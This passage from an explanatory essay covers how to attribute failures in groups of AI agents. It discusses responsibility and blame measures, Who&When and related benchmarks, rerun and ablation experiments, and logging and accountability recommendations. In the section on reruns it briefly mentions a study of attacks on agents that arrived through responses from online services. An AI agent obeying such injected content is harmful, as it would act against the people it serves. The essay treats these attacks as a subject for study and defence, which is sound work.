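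In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern treat causation as a matter of degree. If m is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on a suspected cause, that cause's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(m + 1). In an election won 6–5, every vote for the winner has responsibility 1. In one won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could change the result, so each vote has responsibility 1/6. By this measure, each cooling unit has responsibility 1 when there are two units and 1/2 when there are three.

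A person's *degree of blame* is the degree of responsibility they should have expected, given what they knew. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, gives the example of ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner when only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10. Similarly, if the installer of the second cooling unit thought there was a 5% chance that the room already had one, their blame for the swings is 0.05.

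The *Shapley value* is another way to divide a failure among agents. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing the gains of a coalition. The agents join one at a time, and each agent's share is the average of what its arrival adds, over every possible order of joining. With two cooling units, the growth begins when the second arrives, and each is second in half the orders, so each gets one half. With three units, the growth still begins when the second arrives, and each is second in two of the six orders, so each gets one third.

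These shares always add up to the whole failure, and identical agents get equal shares, but the shares do not show what to change. Suppose three weaker units each have k = 0.7. The multiplier is −0.4 with two of them and −1.1 with all three, so the growth begins only when the third is added, and each unit again gets one third. Removing one unit would stop the growth in this room but not in the room with k = 1.2. The degree of responsibility does distinguish the two rooms, since it is 1 for each weaker unit and 1/2 for each stronger one. But it does not identify the repair that keeps all three stronger units, which is to halve each k to 0.6 and so bring the multiplier to −0.8.

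### Programs that look for the mistake

Groups of language-model agents usually leave a written log, so researchers have tried to automate the search for causes. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 such groups. Most of the groups were generated automatically and took at most ten steps, while runs of a hand-built system could take as many as 130. Three experts spent about 84 hours identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure of 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

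The experts looked for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the agent that made this error and the step where it occurred, using three methods. The model read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time until it noticed a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake.

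Reading the whole log at once was the best method for identifying the agent, and was correct 53.5% of the time. Random guessing would have been correct 29% of the time on the short logs and 12% on the long ones. Reading one step at a time was the best method for finding the step, but was correct only 14.2% of the time. On the short logs, this method found the step in 25.5% of cases when the model was given the correct answer to the task and in 15.3% when it was not, compared with 19% for random guessing. On the longest logs, the accuracy of all three methods was close to zero.

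The methods were more useful when each one's results were pooled across logs. Over all the logs of the hand-built system, each method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, which may be enough for an engineer choosing which agent to improve.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When, and the best found the step in about half of the short logs and two-fifths of the long ones. Judging by the percentages, they used only 28 long logs. Opus 4.8 got 11 of these right and Opus 5 got 10, so the ranking of the top models means little.

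Zheng and colleagues also examined the internal activity of smaller models. When asked directly, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen found the step in at most 14% of the short logs, while a simple classifier that used the model's internal activity found it in 48%. They conclude that models encode more about the mistake than their answers show. However, they trained the classifier on labels from the same dataset, so it may partly have learned where the experts tended to mark mistakes.

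Incomplete logs cause some of the difficulty. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures, because the logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they read. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full records. With these records, one method identified the step that caused the failure 30% of the time, compared with 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Letting the method rerun the system from suspected steps raised its success rate to 33%.

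The highest score for finding the step comes from *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model for the task. The model found the step in 63% of the failures in a dataset called TracerTraj. Software generated the dataset's labels, partly by planting errors, so the score is not directly comparable with the others.

| Dataset and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best of three methods with GPT-4o (2025) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
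| Who&When, short logs, best models of 2026 | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long logs, best models of 2026 | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| TraceElephant, full records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TracerTraj, ASCon | 81.0% | 63.3% |

### Does a loop have a decisive step?

All these scores assume that each failure has one decisive step, which may be false for a loop. Suppose two cooling units with k = 1.2 start with an error of 1 degree, so that the 20-degree alarm sounds at step 9. An investigator corrects one mistake by making one unit do nothing at one step. The error at that step is multiplied by −0.2 instead of −1.4, which makes every later error a seventh as large. The loop then continues as before, and the alarm sounds at step 15. The delay is the same whichever unit and step the investigator chooses. No single correction prevents the alarm, so none of the actions is decisive.

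If the failure is instead defined as an alarm *within ten steps*, all 18 actions up to step 9 are decisive. Choosing the earliest then puts the blame on the first step, although the units did the same thing at every step.

Zhang and colleagues assume in their definition that the actions after the corrected step are also adjusted "to ensure correctness", which removes the rest of the loop. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets the rest of the run continue without such adjustments. The two definitions will often give the same answer when one wrong fact ruins a task, but they give different answers for the cooling units.

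Some benchmarks exclude loops by design. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a 12,326-failure successor to Who&When. Its creators planted one error in a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This method gives the labels a firmer basis than expert opinion, but it also guarantees that every failure has a single decisive step. A high score would therefore not be evidence that a program can diagnose a loop.

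Even without a loop, experts often disagree about which steps were faulty. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), In, Kim and colleagues at KAIST and Adobe had three experts mark every faulty step in 289 logs. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. One might expect a web search first, for example, while another accepted starting with code. When the researchers sampled several answers from a model, those answers included many of the steps the experts had marked. They conclude that earlier benchmarks underrated models by accepting only one answer. That is plausible, but a test that allows several attempts and accepts several answers is also easier.

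Which step is blamed can also depend on the agents' duties. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 3 and a fact-checking agent approves it at step 5. Zhang and colleagues would blame the first agent, because correcting step 3 would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the mistake was recoverable until step 5. Neither answer is wrong, but a program trained on one rule would score badly under the other.

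*DCFA* (2026) defends the search for a decisive error on the grounds that it leads directly to the most useful place for a repair. That is a good argument when one agent has made one mistake. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an Australian report, uses the term *diffuse causation* for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step. It concludes that such harm can be attributed only to all the participating agents together. This conclusion resembles Halpern's treatment of the three cooling units, but it is too broad if the investigator may also consider decisions made before the failure, such as one person's choice of k = 1.2 and another's decision to put three units in one room.

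### Removing a part and running it again

An ablation applies the but-for test as an experiment: the investigator reruns the system with one part removed and observes whether it still fails. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that claims about why an agent failed need this kind of evidence, because someone who only reads a log cannot distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside the failure. In one set of attacks on agents, they found that 84.9% of the successful ones had arrived through responses from online services. However, 84.6% of the tasks delivered the attack that way, so the high share does not show a weakness in how agents handle such responses. After adjusting for other differences, they found no clear effect of the route.

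Removing parts one at a time will miss an overdetermined failure, as it does with the three cooling units. Testing every combination of agents soon becomes impractical as their number grows, since 20 agents have more than a million combinations. The investigator therefore has to choose the right combinations to test. The 5G experiment, for instance, did not include a run with only the energy agent.

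Removing an agent can change more than the investigator intends. If one of 20 agents leaves an overloaded job queue, the load falls by 5%, which may end the overload even if that agent did nothing unusual. Replacing the agent with a neutral one, as in the test on the line of cars, avoids this problem.

Chance also makes causes hard to find, because groups of language models rarely behave the same way twice. If removing an agent reduces failures from 50% of runs to 40%, an investigator needs nearly 400 runs with the agent and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

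A rerun can also differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and restored it from exact copies. A fixed program then continued the task, using tools that sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the position in the random number sequence, so every copy resumed from the same wrong place. Saving that position removed all the differences.

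An investigator would have missed this error by comparing the copies only with one another, or by checking only whether the task succeeded, because that result never changed. The experiment used no language model, so it does not show how often such errors would lead to a wrong conclusion about real agents. When a model runs on another company's computers, an exact replay may be impossible, and the investigator then has to compare many runs statistically.

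In a shared environment, the starting point of the rerun also affects what it measures. Suppose an agent misreads a message and then damages a file that others use. If the rerun corrects the message in the agent's history but leaves the file damaged, it tests only the effect of what the agent now reads. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the rerun has to begin before the agent damaged the file.

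### When there is only the record

Nobody can rerun a market or a rush hour, which is one reason rival accounts of the Flash Crash survive. An investigator can study the programs that took part, but a learning program may have changed since the failure. If a Q-learner gives new evidence a weight of 10%, then after 20 more updates to one of its estimates, the value from the time of the failure has a weight of only 12% in the current one (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Unless the owner saved the old table of estimates, testing the program will show only how it behaves now.

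Different organisations may also own the records. According to Reid and colleagues, each organisation's logs and monitoring stay within that organisation unless the organisations have built a way to join them. A pricing firm can show what its program charged and which rival prices it observed, but not why the rival's program responded as it did.

Joining the logs requires clocks that agree. On a normal day, orders on Nasdaq responded to price changes in Chicago within about 8 milliseconds. If Nasdaq's clock ran 20 milliseconds behind Chicago's, a response that took 8 milliseconds would appear in the combined log 12 milliseconds before the change that prompted it. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed how programs can order events without accurate clocks by attaching a counter to every message. But these counters cannot order events connected only through something outside the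 recorded messages, such as the movement of cars on a road.

Finally, the investigator has to decide how far back to look. The AWS outage had both a bug that started it and loops that prolonged it, and earlier choices about design and testing lay behind both. Logs don't show where to stop. Stopping too early is risky because the last visible error may be only where somebody noticed the problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming this error "confuses detection with cause".

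### Is there a root cause?

Some safety researchers think it is a mistake to search for a single root cause. The anaesthetist Richard Cook argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that a serious accident in a well-defended system needs several faults at once, each harmless alone, so it is wrong in principle to call any one of them the root cause. Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error, added that investigators construct a cause more than they find one, and that the root cause they name is the point where they stopped looking.

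Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an alternative in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens because nobody enforced some limit on the system's behavior. Investigators using her method, called CAST, work out which limits failed, who or what was supposed to enforce each one, and why their actions seemed sensible to them at the time.

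In the office, the limit is that the values of k must add up to less than 2. Each installer tested one unit and found it safe, but nobody was responsible for counting the units in the room. The fix is to give someone that job or to make each unit report its k to a shared controller. This is more useful than the but-for test, which clears all three units, and more specific than assigning each unit a third of the responsibility. But the analyst needs a model of the loop to identify the limit. Without one, an investigator could list every manager and manual in the building and still not notice that the values of k added up to too much.

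Critics reply that such analyses can leave nobody answerable for the harm if everyone acted sensibly given what they could observe. In medicine, where Cook's ideas were influential, Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in 2009 that hospitals had to balance "no blame" with accountability, for example by penalizing doctors who repeatedly refuse to wash their hands despite training and working sinks. In a market, a company that profited from a pricing program it never tested against others could blame the harm on the market's complexity.

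The critics are right that a failure with many causes can still have someone to blame. The degree of blame separates blame from causation because it depends on what the installer knew. The installer who thought there was a 5% chance of another unit in the room had a degree of blame of 0.05. An installer who knew that the other unit was there, and what the two would do together, would have a degree of blame of 1, even with the same units and the same swings. Cook and Dekker are more persuasive about repair, since punishing even the installer who knew would do nothing to stop the next one from making the room unstable.

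### What operators should record

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute suggest assigning accountability in advance to roles such as a system's owner or the person who approved it, so that accountability does not depend on finding one decisive actor after a failure. They wrote their report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it on 10 August 2026. The report offers guidance and creates no legal duties.

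For a group of agents under one organisation, one recommendation is to log the full chain of events, including each agent's actions, the messages it passed on, changes of state, intermediate outputs and the relevant context. Each running copy of an agent should have its own lasting identity, so that an investigator can tell which of 30 identical agents acted. The organisation should link every identity to a named person who answers for that agent.

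When several organisations share an environment, Reid and colleagues add a common identity system and a shared log that no participant can secretly alter. Each organisation would sign its own agents' records. A signature would prevent the organisation from later denying that it had vouched for a record, but it would not prove that the recorded action took place.

On the open internet, even this may not be possible. No authority can issue identities to every agent, and many agents have none that others can verify, so an agent that has caused harm can return under another name.

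Researchers who study attribution ask for more technical detail. TraceElephant's records include everything an agent read before each step, its configuration, the raw results from its tools, and a working copy of the system. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who relies on a rerun to report how often restored runs matched an unaltered original.

Reid and colleagues note that better records help when the chain of events is incomplete or the decisive step is hard to identify, but not when there is no decisive step. To diagnose a loop, an investigator also needs to know how strongly each program responded to what it observed, and how old its observations were. In the office, a perfect log would show each unit removing 1.2 times the error, as its maker intended. The investigator would still have to add the three figures to find that the total was above 2.
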